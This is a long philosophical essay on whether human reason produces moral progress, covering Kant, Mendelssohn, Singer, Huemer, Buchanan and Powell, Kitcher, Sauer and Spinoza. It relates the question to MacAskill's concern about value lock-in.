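# Whether reason brings moral progress, and what the answer means for value lock-in

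## What do moral progress through reason and value lock-in mean?

Moral progress is change for the better in a society's moral beliefs, conduct or institutions. Philosophers have long asked whether human reason tends to produce it. The question became prominent during the Enlightenment, the European intellectual movement of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, when writers such as the Marquis de Condorcet expected knowledge and political freedom to advance together. World wars and colonial conquest later made that hope look naive. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Progress*, moral and political philosophers have returned to the idea over the last decade or so, mostly in a more modest form.

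Some philosophers in a newer debate think that one set of values could come to govern human affairs and stay in place for thousands or even millions of years. They call this value lock-in. How bad it would be depends partly on whether later generations, left free to think, would have arrived at better values.

### Change and improvement

Moral change is any shift in a society's moral beliefs, conduct or institutions, for better or worse. Calling a change progress adds a judgement, which needs a standard. Andersson's *Jumping the Hurdles of Moral Progress* uses the philosopher Dan Egonsson's formula for a complete claim of progress: x has made moral progress regarding y in relation to z. Here x is whoever or whatever has progressed, y is the matter in which it has progressed, and z is the point of comparison, usually an earlier time. For example, by giving women the vote, most democracies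 (x) have progressed in political equality (y) since the early twentieth century (z). The Blog of the APA's *Vindicating Moral Progress?* uses the same case to correct a common misreading. Claiming progress means only that things are better than they were, so a person can do so and still criticise the remaining inequalities between men and women.

Many changes bring both gains and losses. Modern life may have given people more individual freedom but less solidarity, and some philosophers doubt that anyone can weigh such things against each other. Andersson proposes a narrower standard. If nobody can say whether a society has progressed in freedom as a whole, we may still be able to say whether it has progressed in personal freedom. This works, but it gives separate judgments instead of the overall one people had hoped for.

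Philosophers also disagree about which standard to use. Peter Singer, a utilitarian, measures progress by how far moral concern has widened, from family and tribe to nation, to humanity and, he hopes, to most animals. Martha Nussbaum uses a list of ten capabilities that she thinks every government should secure, including bodily health, practical reason and play. Others start from changes that nearly everyone now accepts as progress, such as the end of slavery, and ask how they came about. Sauer, Blunden and colleagues report in *Moral progress* (2021) that critics of this last method think it takes the outlook of present-day liberal societies for granted. Their complaint has some force and is a reason to state the standard openly each time, but it hardly justifies giving up on judging progress.

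### Beliefs, conduct and institutions

Moral progress in belief, conduct or institutions does not guarantee progress in the other two. Many people in Western societies have come to believe that animals' interests count and that factory farming is hard to justify, yet most of them still eat its products. In Europe, people came to kill each other less without having changed their minds about killing. Murders fell steeply from about 1450 onwards, and the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell attribute this largely to early modern states getting better at keeping the peace. Women's suffrage is progress in an institution, because the law gave women a vote whatever individual men thought of it.

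Moody-Adams (1999), in *The Idea of Moral Progress*, describes progress in belief as gaining a deeper grasp of moral concepts that people already have, and progress in practices as applying that understanding in behaviour or institutions. *Moral progress in beliefs and practices*, a post on the blog Justice Everywhere, questions whether insight comes first and practice follows. The decline in murder suggests that practice can improve without insight coming first.

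On what Sauer and colleagues call the broad conception, any morally desirable change counts as moral progress, even a fall in murder that nobody reasoned their way to. Buchanan and Powell prefer a narrow conception, on which the change must come from people using or improving their moral powers. If a tyrant dies of cancer, the world improves, but on the narrow conception nobody has made moral progress. The broad conception is more useful for describing history because it doesn't assume what caused a change. But on that conception, a long list of improvements is not evidence that reason brings moral progress unless someone also shows that reason caused them.

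### What "through reason" can mean

The simplest accounts of moral progress through reason describe one person thinking. Singer thinks people who set aside group loyalty, custom and their own desires can see that their interests matter no more than anyone else's, and that consistency then leads them to act on it. Victor Kumar and Richmond Campbell describe a less austere process, in which a person notices that their feelings about a case conflict with their beliefs and, over time, revises one or the other.

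Public debate may succeed where solitary thought fails. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier accepts that people on their own mostly look for arguments to defend what they already think. But in small, well-run groups, they do change their minds when others show them that a decision cannot be justified. The philosopher Philip Kitcher sets a more demanding standard, an ideal conversation in which everyone affected by a practice takes part, fully informed and sympathetic to one another.

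Reason can also work through institutions that learn by trial and error. A society tries a rule, finds that it causes resentment or harm, and adjusts it. The adjusted rule then passes to people who may never have heard the arguments. The economist Friedrich Hayek had something like this in mind when he wrote that reason's advances "consist in finding out where it has been wrong".

But people can learn without improving morally. The critical theorist Rahel Jaeggi defines progress as learning from experience and solving problems, so as to avoid ranking societies by their values. In *Trust the Process*, Sauer (2025) objects that the Wannsee Conference would then count as progress, because Nazi officials there applied what they had learned to the problem of how to murder millions of people. The objection seems right, and it also applies to debate and private argument, since clever people can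 reason well in the service of a terrible end. An optimist about reason therefore has to explain why reasoning should correct people's ends as well as their means.

These are three separate claims, so evidence against one may not weaken the others. If psychologists show that individuals mostly rationalise, that is strong evidence against the claim that people reasoning alone bring moral progress, but much weaker evidence against the claim that parliaments, a free press or courts of appeal do.

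### Possible, probable or inevitable

To "expect" progress can also mean several things. G. W. F. Hegel thought progress was inevitable. On his account, world history is the process by which Spirit realises freedom, in stages running from the ancient East through Greece and Rome to the German world, and even wars and other disasters serve that purpose. Karl Marx also thought progress was inevitable, but he believed the development of material and technological resources drove it, not Spirit. Few philosophers now defend either theory.

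The claim at the other end is only that progress is possible. Moody-Adams (2017), in *Moral Progress and Human Agency*, argues that people must believe at least this much to be confident that their actions have any morally constructive point. That may well be true of human motivation, but it doesn't show that progress will happen, since progress could be possible and still very unlikely.

The claim that progress is probable, usually under stated conditions, falls between these two. Immanuel Kant's view is close to this, although scholars dispute how to read him. On the interpretation that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy favours, Kant left the future open but thought that people who reason well, under republican governments at peace with one another, would become free over time. Most of the present argument concerns conditional claims of this kind. Kitcher and others who defend progress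 today concede that it has been haphazard so far, and hope to make it more frequent and secure.

### Better by whose lights?

Moral realists hold that there are moral truths that do not depend on what anyone thinks or feels, and they see moral progress as the discovery of these truths. Singer, a realist, sees the decline of racism and sexism as people coming to recognise that everyone's interests deserve equal consideration, which was true all along. Thomas Nagel, also a realist, holds that some moral truths are accessible only to people with the right concepts. Anyone could always recognise that pain is bad, but people living under feudalism could not have discovered the reasons for religious freedom by thinking harder, because they lacked the modern ideas of political legitimacy and individual autonomy.

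Anti-realists deny that such independent truths exist. Pragmatists like Kitcher treat morality as a social technology for living together, which improves as it solves problems better. It has no final design to approach, so Kitcher speaks of "progress from" rather than "progress to". The relativist Jesse Prinz is more sceptical. Prinz argues that a society that swaps one set of values for another has undergone a conversion, and that the new values look better to its members because they judge by those values. Prinz allows that a change may leave people's values more consistent or their lives happier. Those are improvements by standards people care about, but Prinz does not call them moral improvements.

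People can therefore ask whether reason brings moral progress without being moral realists. Hanno Sauer even argues, in *Moral Teleology*, that realism cannot account for moral progress. A realist could ask whether reasoning brings people closer to the moral truth, a pragmatist whether it helps them notice and fix problems between them, and Prinz whether it increases consistency or well-being. The question arises for everyone except those who reject every moral standard or think that nobody can ever know one.

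### Value lock-in

The philosopher William MacAskill defines longtermism as the view that "positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time". Its defenders argue that future people matter morally, that there may be enormous numbers of them, and that people alive now can affect how well those future lives go.

MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* (2022) made value lock-in one of longtermism's central worries. It defines lock-in as an event that causes one value system, or one set of value systems, to "persist for an extremely long time" (quoted in Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism*). The definition does not require the values to be bad, a single creed to win outright, or the result to last forever.

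Others define lock-in more narrowly. The EA Forum's *Value lock-in* describes a state in which the values that determine the long-term future "can no longer be altered". MacAskill returned to the problem in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) and found this sort of wording too strict. A ruling group might shape society to its liking indefinitely, with members who could change their minds but never do. This is a central case of lock-in, but a definition that requires change to be impossible excludes it.

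MacAskill prefers a definition from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, which is based on uncertainty about which values will end up guiding the powerful. Many different values might do so before a lock-in, but only a much smaller range has any real chance afterwards. As with a roulette wheel, nobody can say where the ball will land during the spin, but the ball's wild motion isn't a sign that it will never settle. On this definition, no sharp boundary separates lock-in from ordinary path dependence, in which later outcomes depend on earlier events that could have gone otherwise.

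Contingency is the degree to which a moral change might not have happened had events gone differently. Convergence is the movement of people with different starting values towards the same values. A contingent change can still be good, but if the great moral improvements of the past were highly contingent, we should not count on more of them happening on their own. Strong convergence through reasoning would be more reassuring, because the values people reached would then depend less on the values they started with.

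MacAskill compares society to molten glass, which a glassblower can work into many shapes until it cools. Chinese philosophy was soft during the Hundred Schools of Thought, an age of rival doctrines, and had hardened by the Song dynasty. MacAskill thinks the world as a whole is soft now. Schliesser (2022), in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, objects that MacAskill offers no measure of how soft a society is, and at times describes the present as a "single global culture", which seems to conflict with the claim that the world is still soft. This objection weakens the case that the present is a special moment, but not the concept of lock-in, which requires only that values could harden at some time.

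### Why values last, and why it matters

Values can last because people have converged on them. Groups that once disagreed may have argued, lived with the consequences and reached an agreement that none of them wants to change. Values can also last because no invasion, new technology, generation with different views or other change disturbs them. Or someone may enforce them. MacAskill attributes the turbulence of history so far to the limits on rulers, who die, cannot fix their successors' values, and face rebels, rivals and unexpected events. MacAskill thinks advanced AI could remove many of those limits.

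Moral progress through reason and value lock-in can be hard to tell apart from the outside. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson complains that MacAskill conflates two routes to stable values. A lasting power might take over the world and forbid deviation, or competition among many groups might make the "fittest" values the most common. Competition can leave everybody in agreement without persuading anyone, since the groups that disagreed may have shrunk or disappeared. MacAskill also insists that a higher birth rate or faster economic growth does not make a society morally superior. Agreement is therefore weak evidence for a set of values until we know how people came to agree.

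If reason tends to improve values, values that someone locks in early will probably contain mistakes that later people would have corrected. MacAskill therefore wants humanity to make "as much moral progress as possible before any point of lock-in". To take Nagel's example, feudal lords with the power to fix their values permanently would have ruled out religious freedom without knowing that there was anything to rule out.

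If moral change is mostly chance or drift, we can't expect such a gain from waiting, and the values of the next century could as easily be worse. People who are content with present values then have a motive to lock them in now. Hanson suspects that a great many people already believe they know the best values, fear that those values would lose an open contest, and so favour rules to limit it. And if Spinoza was right that the same passions return under every new order, a change of official values may not go very deep, even one meant to be permanent.

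## Why expect reason to improve morals?

In *The Conflict of the Faculties* (1798), Immanuel Kant described three courses that humankind's moral history could take over the long run: steady decline, which he called "moral terrorism"; steady improvement, or "eudaimonism"; and endless fluctuation within fixed limits, or "abderitism". Merritt, in *Mendelssohn and Kant on Human Progress*, traces the last name to Abdera, a Greek city whose people had a reputation for stupidity. Kant's readers knew Abdera from a satirical novel by Christoph Wieland, in which the philosopher Democritus comes home wise from his travels to a town full of fools. An abderitist likewise thinks that individuals become wiser and better while humankind as a whole stays where it was.

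Kant quickly dismissed the idea of moral decline, since a species that kept getting worse would already have destroyed itself. Merritt remarks that we may be doing that now. The serious alternative to improvement was fluctuation, an idea Kant knew from a friend's work.

### Individuals and humankind

Moses Mendelssohn, a Jewish philosopher in Berlin, defended fluctuation in *Jerusalem* (1783). He was answering G. E. Lessing, who had compared humankind to a single pupil whom God sends to school and raises from childhood to maturity. Lessing treated the Hebrew Bible as a primer that the child outgrew when Christ came, so Mendelssohn had a particular reason to dislike the comparison, but his objection is general. In the modernised translation by Early Modern Texts, he argues that in almost every century humankind is child, adult and old man at the same time, in different parts of the world.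 He says that each person makes progress along their own path, while humankind takes a few steps forward, slides back faster, and keeps about the same amount of virtue and vice in every age. He asked readers to put their theories aside and look at what had happened.

Kant replied ten years later, after Mendelssohn's death, in *On the Common Saying* (1793). He begins by saying that watching a species climb towards virtue and fall back again might move a spectator for a while, but in the long run the tragedy turns into a farce. This is not evidence against fluctuation, because our actual history could be pointless to watch.

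A better argument starts from a premise that Kant and Mendelssohn shared, that providence equips every kind of creature to develop its natural abilities fully. But reason needs trial, practice and teaching, and nobody lives long enough to develop it fully. Kant's "Idea for a Universal History" (1784) therefore argues that the species develops it instead, with each generation passing its enlightenment on to the next. Culture does seem to advance this way. Kant concludes that we may suppose morals advance too, and that anyone who disagrees has to prove it.

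As Merritt points out, this put the burden on Mendelssohn, who accepted the premise about providence. It puts much less of a burden on anyone who doesn't accept that premise. The step from culture to morals is also doubtful. The Stoics had supplied much of this picture of human development, yet the Stoic Seneca saw no reason to think that inventions make people better. His example was the improved loom, which had given Rome see-through clothes.

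Kant's main argument, which doesn't depend on any premise about culture, is that every generation has a duty to act so that posterity becomes better. He reasons that nobody can have a duty to do the impossible, so we must assume that improvement is possible. Evidence from the past could release us from the duty only if it proved improvement impossible. Past failure alone doesn't prove that, since people had also failed to fly until they built balloons. Kant adds that Mendelssohn, who worked hard for the enlightenment of his own people, must have hoped that others would carry on the work.

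McCloughan (2003), in *Kant's Theory of Progress*, is sympathetic to Kant but finds this a thin basis for believing in progress. Because the argument takes nothing from history, no historical evidence can refute it, but it also gives a doubter no reason to think that the future will be unlike the past. The comparison with balloons is weak too, since inventors already had a long record of success. According to *Duty, nature, right*, Kant also has no conclusive answer to how individuals might act on such a duty. Kant writes that progress will be "interrupted from time to time" but never broken off. That sounds like a prediction, but the duty argument supports only the claim that progress is possible.

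Kant looked for evidence of moral progress. In 1793 he suggested that loud complaints about moral decay were a sign of rising standards, because people judge themselves more severely as they improve morally. In 1798 he pointed to foreign spectators of the French Revolution, many of whom openly sympathised with the republicans although they had nothing to gain and risked trouble with the censors. Kant took this as evidence that humankind has a moral character, at least as a predisposition. McCloughan defends the inference, noting that Germans had little selfish reason to cheer for a republic so far away. Their sympathy does seem to show that people can care about justice for strangers. But Mendelssohn could have accepted all of this and still regarded the 1790s as a temporary upward swing.

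Kant also described a mechanism that requires very little virtue. States arm against each other, armies grow, and governments borrow to pay for them until the cost becomes unbearable. The people who pay for the wars then insist on deciding whether to fight them, and they mostly decide against it because they don't want to impoverish themselves. In Kant's words, "impotence must eventually bring about what good will ought to have done". The critic Friedrich Schlegel, reviewing Kant's *Perpetual Peace* in 1796, complained that a similar account in it didn't address whether humanity's inner development leads to peace. If taxpayers forced peace on their rulers only to avoid the expense of war, that would count as moral progress on the broad conception, but not on Buchanan and Powell's narrow one.

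Scholars still argue about whether Kant was entitled to disagree with Mendelssohn. Paul Guyer thinks he wasn't. For Kant, becoming better means freely adopting the right ends, and only an individual can do that, so it is hard to see how a species could improve. Merritt answers from *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason* (1793), where Kant says that people corrupt one another simply by living side by side. Someone who has resolved to be good can't count on staying good in such company, and needs a community that has virtue as its common aim. If that is right, Mendelssohn was wrong to think that individuals can go on improving while humankind stays as it is. But this doesn't show that humankind will improve, since bad company might instead stop individuals from improving.

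Kant drew one consequence that bears directly on value lock-in. In *On the Common Saying*, he argues that a people could not pass a law fixing certain articles of faith for ever, because the law would prevent later generations from gaining religious insight and correcting old errors. He concludes that a contract to that effect would be void. This argument requires only that later generations might know better, and that possibility is all the argument from duty establishes.

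The Marquis de Condorcet, writing during the Terror and shortly before he died in prison, had fewer doubts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he shared his hopes for knowledge and freedom with the economist and minister Turgot, and both thought that even wars can help in the long run by uniting scattered peoples. Condorcet expected inequality to shrink both between and within nations, and he set no limit to human improvement. On this view, progress is close to inevitable. The view's weak point is its assumption that people who know more will want better things, since the states that fought the two world wars were among the most scientifically advanced up to that time.

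### Giving reasons to others

Peter Singer's *The Expanding Circle* (1981) describes how reasoning could change people's ends as well as their means. Singer starts with the altruism that humans inherited, which favours relatives, people who reciprocate and, to some extent, members of the same group. Once such creatures can talk, they begin to ask each other for justifications. If I take the largest share of the food and you ask me why, "because I wanted it" will not satisfy you or anyone else. I need a reason that the others could accept, such as that I did most of the hunting. That reason will then apply to you when you do most of the hunting.

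Anyone who defends their conduct to a group has to appeal to considerations that don't depend on who they are. Once they accept this within the group, they can ask why it should apply only there. Their group is one among many, just as each of them is one member among many. Unless someone can point to a relevant difference between insiders and outsiders, consistency requires giving equal weight to the interests of both. Singer compares reasoning to an escalator, because people who step on can't know in advance how far it will carry them. His example is Thomas Hobbes, who is said to have opened Euclid at a theorem that looked impossible, traced the proof back step by step, and ended up convinced.

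People might reach the conclusion and ignore it. Singer answers that most of us dislike being caught in a contradiction, especially in public. He cites Gunnar Myrdal's *An American Dilemma* (1944), a study of race in the United States. It described white Americans who professed equality, practised segregation and found it increasingly uncomfortable to defend both. On this account, moral concern will probably widen wherever people have to justify themselves to one another for a long time. This isn't inevitable, because fear and self-interest work against it and people can always refuse to argue.

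But consistency alone may not take anyone that far. "Everyone should put their own country first" is a consistent principle, since a nationalist can accept that foreigners should favour their own countries too. Singer replies that such a rule itself needs an impartial defence. Some partial rules have one. Children generally do better when parents look after their own, so there are impartial reasons for letting parents do so. Nobody can give such reasons for a rule that favours one race.

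This is a good reply to anyone who already thinks that outsiders deserve a justification, but most slave owners did not think they owed their slaves one. Singer explains how concern can spread among people who have to answer to each other, but something else, such as trade, migration or the threat of revolt, has to make them answer to new people. Hanno Sauer's *Moral Teleology* gives these outside causes a larger role. It treats the widening of moral concern as one of many types of moral progress, and often as a by-product. As societies grow, they share the benefits of cooperation with more people and on fairer terms, so discrimination against outsiders declines.

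### The liberal trend

If Singer is right, people who argue for long enough should end up with more impartial values, wherever they started. Michael Huemer thinks that something like this has happened. Huemer's paper "A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skeptics" (2016) collects changes from the last few centuries. Slavery lost its legal standing, courts in many countries stopped using torture as a matter of routine, women gained the vote and democracy spread. Rulers who wage wars of conquest now usually call them something else. Huemer describes the common direction as liberal, in a broad sense that covers the moral equality of persons, respect for the individual, and opposition to gratuitous coercion and violence. The argument from this trend runs roughly as follows:

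1. Moral views have moved in the same broad direction on many issues and in many societies.
2. Biological evolution is too slow to explain changes that took a few centuries, and chance would have sent different issues and different societies in different directions.
3. If liberal values are true, and people can gradually see past the biases that once hid this from them, we should expect just such a trend.
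4. The best explanation of the trend is therefore that people have been finding moral truths.

Huemer aims this argument at sceptics who think evolution and culture fully explain our moral beliefs, with no role for truth. It also supports optimism. If past improvements came from discovery, further ones are probable, as they are in science, though they aren't guaranteed, because old biases can return.

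How strongly shared values suggest that societies discovered a moral truth depends on whether other explanations account for them equally well. One such explanation is shared wealth. People who no longer worry about hunger may come to care more about personal freedom, whether or not freedom has any objective importance, and survey researchers have found patterns that fit this. Another is Western power. European empires and later the United States spread their laws, schools and entertainment across the world, and other countries had good practical reasons to imitate them. If two societies copied a third, their agreement is very little evidence that all three discovered the same truth independently.

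Neither wealth nor power explains the trend well by itself. Oil made several Gulf monarchies very rich without making them liberal. British rule introduced criminal penalties for homosexual acts in India and much of Africa, so Western influence was not always liberal. Anti-colonial movements used the language of equality against European empires, and imperial power does not easily explain why they did. A defender of Huemer can add that power explains at most how liberal values spread beyond the West, not why Western societies that had burned heretics and traded slaves came to hold them.

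Jeroen Hopster's "Explaining Historical Moral Convergence" (2020) gives a stronger rival explanation by combining several causes: socialisation, converging economies and technologies, lessons from history, people's efforts to make their views consistent, and the cooperation problems that globalising societies face. Together these could produce the trend even if there were no moral truths to find. This seriously weakens Huemer's case for moral realism. It does less damage to the idea that reason improves morals, because learning from history and seeking consistency are both ways of reasoning.

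Realists argue that moral truths explain why cultures have moved from disagreement towards shared values. In *Moral Teleology*, Sauer rejects the premise that cultures disagreed to begin with, citing evidence from many cultures and periods of wide agreement on basic values and on how to cooperate. He may be right about the most general values, but people who all value fairness can still disagree bitterly about who is entitled to it, and most of the changes on Huemer's list concern that kind of disagreement.

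### Safety and inclusive morality

In these explanations, wealth and security compete with reason. In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell combine all three. They argue against writers they call "evoconservatives", who claim that evolution shaped human morality for life in small rival groups and that concern for strangers will therefore always be weak. Buchanan and Powell accept much of this evolutionary account but think it supports a different conclusion.

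They argue that humans inherited a flexible response to strangers, not a fixed hostility. Many traits are flexible in this way. Some water fleas, for example, grow a pointed helmet only if the water around them carries chemical traces of predators. For early humans, strangers could mean infection, attack or competition for scarce food, so it made sense to shut them out when such dangers were near and to trade or intermarry with them otherwise. People still respond to signs of these dangers by narrowing their moral circle. Where medicine, policing and a working economy remove those signs, inclusive morality has a chance to develop.

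The theory also partly explains moral regress. Nazi propaganda compared Jews to vermin and carriers of disease. On Buchanan and Powell's account, language like this triggers the response to danger in people who are in no danger, so a ruler can narrow a society's moral concern even when its real circumstances haven't changed.

Safety lets people use what Buchanan and Powell call open-ended normativity, the human ability to examine and change the rules one lives by. It doesn't make anyone more inclusive on its own. A critic could object that if inclusive values come and go with the level of threat, safety causes the change and reasoning only justifies it. Buchanan and Powell can point to the treatment of animals in reply. Animals can't repay kindness or take revenge for cruelty, so a group gains nothing in cooperation by giving them moral standing. People came to think that animals matter partly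 because others argued that they do. This is a good example, but it shows progress in belief more than in conduct.

If people need good institutions before they can become inclusive, but must already be fairly inclusive to build them, it is not clear how the safe conditions could first arise. Institutions can probably begin for other reasons. Early modern rulers wanted to collect taxes and put down feuds, and Kant's citizens want to stop paying for wars. Inclusive morality can then develop in the peace that follows.

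In Buchanan and Powell's account, moral progress is possible, and more probable under particular conditions. It is also easy to lose, since an epidemic or a long slump could bring back the signs of danger. Sauer's *Moral Teleology* also denies that our evolved psychology seriously limits progress, but for a different reason. Buchanan and Powell think evolutionary explanations can't fully account for inclusive morality, whereas Sauer thinks cultural evolution, in which societies pass on some practices and drop others, explains it well enough.

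### Progress without a final goal

Philip Kitcher's pragmatist account begins even further back. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it, between 1.8 million and 10,000 years ago humans lived in small groups that competed for scarce resources. Their characteristic problem was what Kitcher calls altruism failure, in which members ignore each other's interests or desires. For example, a hunter might eat the whole kill while others go hungry. Where this happened, groups often cooperated badly and sometimes fell into destructive conflict.

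Some groups developed a remedy, a capacity for normative guidance. Kitcher distinguishes sharing from feeling generous, and the hunter may now share because a rule requires it, without feeling any more generous than before. Over many generations people added rules of fairness, punishments, ideas of a good life, and ways of teaching and interpreting all of these. Moral progress consists in refining these rules, ideas and practices so that they deal better with altruism failures. New failures keep appearing as groups grow and circumstances change, so the work has no natural end.

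On this view progress is possible and has sometimes occurred, but nothing makes it probable.

But a group can solve its own altruism failures and still raid its neighbours, and it may do so more effectively because its members now trust each other. The evolutionary story about early humans gives no basis for calling this a moral fault. Kitcher's answer is the ideal conversation, in which the neighbours would have a say. That addresses the problem of raiding, but it adds a requirement that doesn't come from the evolutionary story and that resembles the impartiality Singer hoped to get from reasoning alone.

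We can judge progress by the problems solved without naming a final goal, but we still need some view of what counts as a problem. Friedrich Hayek, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy places in the same evolutionary family, measured progress by how well social arrangements satisfy people's desires, and took trade as a leading example. A market that made most people richer but ignored the wishes of a few would be clear progress for Hayek, while for Kitcher it might contain an altruism failure that still needs attention.

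*Moral Teleology* makes a stronger claim than Kitcher about the odds of moral progress. Sauer argues that social change is biased towards moral improvement, although no purpose guides it and no perfect society lies at the end. Sauer attributes this bias to the way each generation learns from the one before, claiming that this process filters social changes and is more likely to preserve good ones than bad ones.

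Several mechanisms drive moral progress. Scientific findings discredit beliefs about differences between groups, which weakens the prejudices that relied on them. People try new ways of living and show their neighbours that an oppressive custom was never necessary. Social movements demand rights and sometimes win them. Institutions then preserve these gains for later generations. Sauer therefore places moral progress mainly in institutions rather than in individual minds, which is close to the reverse of Mendelssohn's view.

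Sauer takes the motto "things refuse to be mismanaged for long" from an essay by Ralph Waldo Emerson. In Emerson's examples, taxes that are too high bring in nothing, juries stop convicting when the criminal law is too savage, and the governor's life is not safe if the government is cruel. Bad arrangements provoke resistance, which tends to correct them. Sauer claims that progress is probable if people leave these mechanisms in working order, but adds that people can sabotage them and that episodes of decline will always occur.

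Prinz's objection about conversion applies to this claim as much as to any other. Sauer sees no reason to think our judgements about progress are especially unreliable, and argues that the case for moral decline is weak. He notes that people in Assyria were already complaining about the young and predicting social collapse 4,000 years ago.

Emerson's examples suggest a more specific worry. In each of them, the people who suffer from a bad arrangement can make it harder to maintain, as when taxpayers hide their money or jurors refuse to convict. Farm animals and people who haven't been born yet can't do this. A bias towards improvement that depends on resistance will be weakest for them, and progress for them has to rely much more on argument. Storing moral gains in institutions carries a similar risk, because courts, schools and constitutions can preserve a society's mistakes as well as its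 improvements.

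## Why did Spinoza expect unreason to keep returning?

Optimists from Kant to Sauer expect enlightenment, the habit of impartial argument or better institutions to build up over the generations. Baruch Spinoza, a Dutch philosopher who died in 1677, gave reasons to think that human motives don't improve over time. In his view, every generation is as liable to fear, envy, hope and anger as the one before, and knowing what is good doesn't protect anyone from them. If that is right, unreason will return under each new government and creed.

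Spinoza's own life gave him evidence that unreason would keep returning, even though he lived in one of the most tolerant countries in Europe. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Spinoza's Political Philosophy* (2008), Amsterdam's Jewish community expelled him in 1656 for "abominable heresies". His friend Adriaan Koerbagh died in 1669 after the Dutch authorities imprisoned him for blasphemy. In 1672, when French troops had overrun several Dutch cities, a mob killed Johan de Witt, who had led the republic Spinoza supported, and de Witt's brother Cornelis. By one account, Spinoza's landlord had to stop him from going to the scene with a sign calling the killers the worst of barbarians.

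### Why knowing better is not enough

In Part 4 of the *Ethics*, Spinoza argues that nobody can ever be free of passions. By passions he means emotions and desires that come largely from outside causes, such as fear at bad news.

Spinoza starts from the axiom that for any individual thing in nature, there is something stronger that can destroy it. A human being's power is therefore limited, and the power of outside causes is infinitely greater. Spinoza thinks that if someone could undergo only changes that came from their own nature, they would never die. Either their own power would have to keep them alive, which it is too limited to do, or the whole of nature would have to be arranged for their benefit, which would make them infinite. He regards both as absurd, so he concludes that outside causes act on everyone and that people are always subject to passions.

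Spinoza argues that the strength of a passion depends on how powerful its outside cause is compared with us, so a passion can overwhelm everything else a person is trying to do. His most important claim for moral progress is that only a contrary and stronger affect can restrain an affect. A true belief can't do this merely by being true. He compares this to the sun, which looks about two hundred feet away. Someone who learns the real distance stops making the mistake, but the sun still looks just as near.

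For Spinoza, knowledge of good and evil has some force because it is itself an affect, a pleasure or pain of which we are conscious. But present things move us more than future ones, and things we think certain more than things we think merely possible. A drinker may know that another glass will make tomorrow miserable and still drink it because the pleasure is immediate. Spinoza says in a note that this is why people are "moved by opinion more readily than by true reason".

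Spinoza could accept much of Singer's account of how argument changes people. But in Spinoza's view, argument changes people because they dislike contradicting themselves in public, so it will fail whenever fear or ambition is stronger than that dislike.

The proof shows that outside causes will always affect us. It doesn't show how much they will affect us, or that the resulting passions, which include hope and pity, must be harmful. In part 5 of the *Ethics*, Spinoza says that clear understanding may not destroy the passions but can reduce them to a very small part of the mind. He therefore thought that a person could improve a great deal, but that doing so was very hard. A theory of politics has to deal with all the people who never get far.

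### A politics for people as they are

Spinoza begins his unfinished *Political Treatise* by complaining that philosophers treat the passions as vices people fall into by their own fault, and praise a human nature that doesn't exist. As a result, he says, their political theories would work only in a utopia. He proposes to study love, hate, envy and anger as one might study heat, cold and thunder, which are inconvenient but have definite causes.

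Spinoza lists what he takes to be certain about human beings. They pity those who are doing badly, envy those who are doing well, and are more inclined to revenge than to mercy. Each wants everyone else to live by his own way of thinking, so they quarrel, and the winner takes more pride in having harmed the loser than in having gained anything. Religion teaches them to love their neighbours, and they believe it, but the belief is strong only at the point of death, when illness has worn the passions out, and in houses of worship, where nobody does business. It has no effect in the marketplace or at court, where people need it most. He says that anyone who thinks a multitude divided over public affairs could live by reason alone is "captive to a myth".

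If this is accurate, people can sincerely profess a better morality than their ancestors and still act as their ancestors did when money or rank is at stake. In the *Theological-Political Treatise* (1670), Spinoza similarly says that virtue has always been extremely rare, and that the ancient Hebrews who had the original texts of God's law were no more obedient than anyone else.

Spinoza expected unreason to keep returning partly because people keep running into bad luck. In the Early Modern Texts version, he says that people would not fall into superstition if they could manage all their affairs by a definite plan, or if they never met with misfortune. Since they can't, they keep getting frightened, and frightened people will believe almost anything. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Spinoza blamed ambitious clergy in particular for exploiting this fear by keeping people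 anxious about damnation and turning that anxiety against dissenters. Buchanan and Powell give fear a similar role, but they are more hopeful about removing its causes.

Spinoza also doubted that anyone would invent a much better form of government. He says in the *Political Treatise* that experience has already shown every kind of state in which people can live in harmony. He reasons that people can't live without common laws and that very shrewd men have always worked on them, so they have probably come across anything useful by now. This is the weakest of his claims, because when he wrote, no country gave all its adults the vote or insured them against unemployment and old age. Even if later states have only recombined old parts such as assemblies, courts and taxes, the new combinations have changed people's lives enormously, and Spinoza spends much of the book designing combinations of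 his own. In his model monarchy, all land is public, citizens pay rent for it instead of peacetime taxes, and only citizens serve in the army.

### Changing tyrants without ending tyranny

Spinoza's main historical evidence is in chapter 18 of the *Theological-Political Treatise*. He says there that peoples have often replaced one tyrant with another but have never abolished tyranny itself, and he calls the English a terrible example of this. He doesn't name the rulers, but Hayyim Rothman's *Reason's Rebellion, or Anarchism Out of the Sources of Spinozism* (2016) identifies them as Charles I, Oliver Cromwell and Charles II.

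In January 1649 the victors in the English Civil Wars executed Charles I. The American Presbyterian Church's *The Lord Protector* recounts that about a week later the House of Commons voted to abolish the House of Lords, and the next day it declared the office of king unnecessary, burdensome and dangerous to liberty. By the end of 1653 Cromwell, Parliament's leading general, was ruling as Lord Protector. Spinoza considered him a monarch under another name, who destroyed the royal family and its friends and then started a war to distract the people. In 1660 the English brought back the dead king's son as Charles II. Spinoza thought they had shed a great deal of blood only to violate their lawful king's rights and make everything worse.

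He explains the failure by the new ruler's position. People who are used to kings won't respect any lesser authority, so whoever replaces a king has to become something like one. The new ruler also sees that citizens are proud of having killed his predecessor, and he takes this as a warning. To be safe he has to avenge the killing, but he can hardly do that without defending the dead tyrant's cause and following his example. The *Political Treatise* suggests that Machiavelli may have wanted to teach the same lesson, that people who kill a prince without removing the causes of his tyranny give the next prince more to fear, and so more reason to be a tyrant.

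Hasana Sharp (2013), in *Violenta imperia nemo continuit diu*, describes the same trap from the subjects' side. People who have lived under oppression have had little chance to learn what would serve them better. They revolt out of fear and desperation, without seeing what keeps the tyranny in place. Omri Boehm, reviewing Jonathan Israel's *Democratic Enlightenment*, concludes that Spinoza thought revolutions were bound to fail because the masses are too quickly pleased with new rulers who haven't yet disappointed them.

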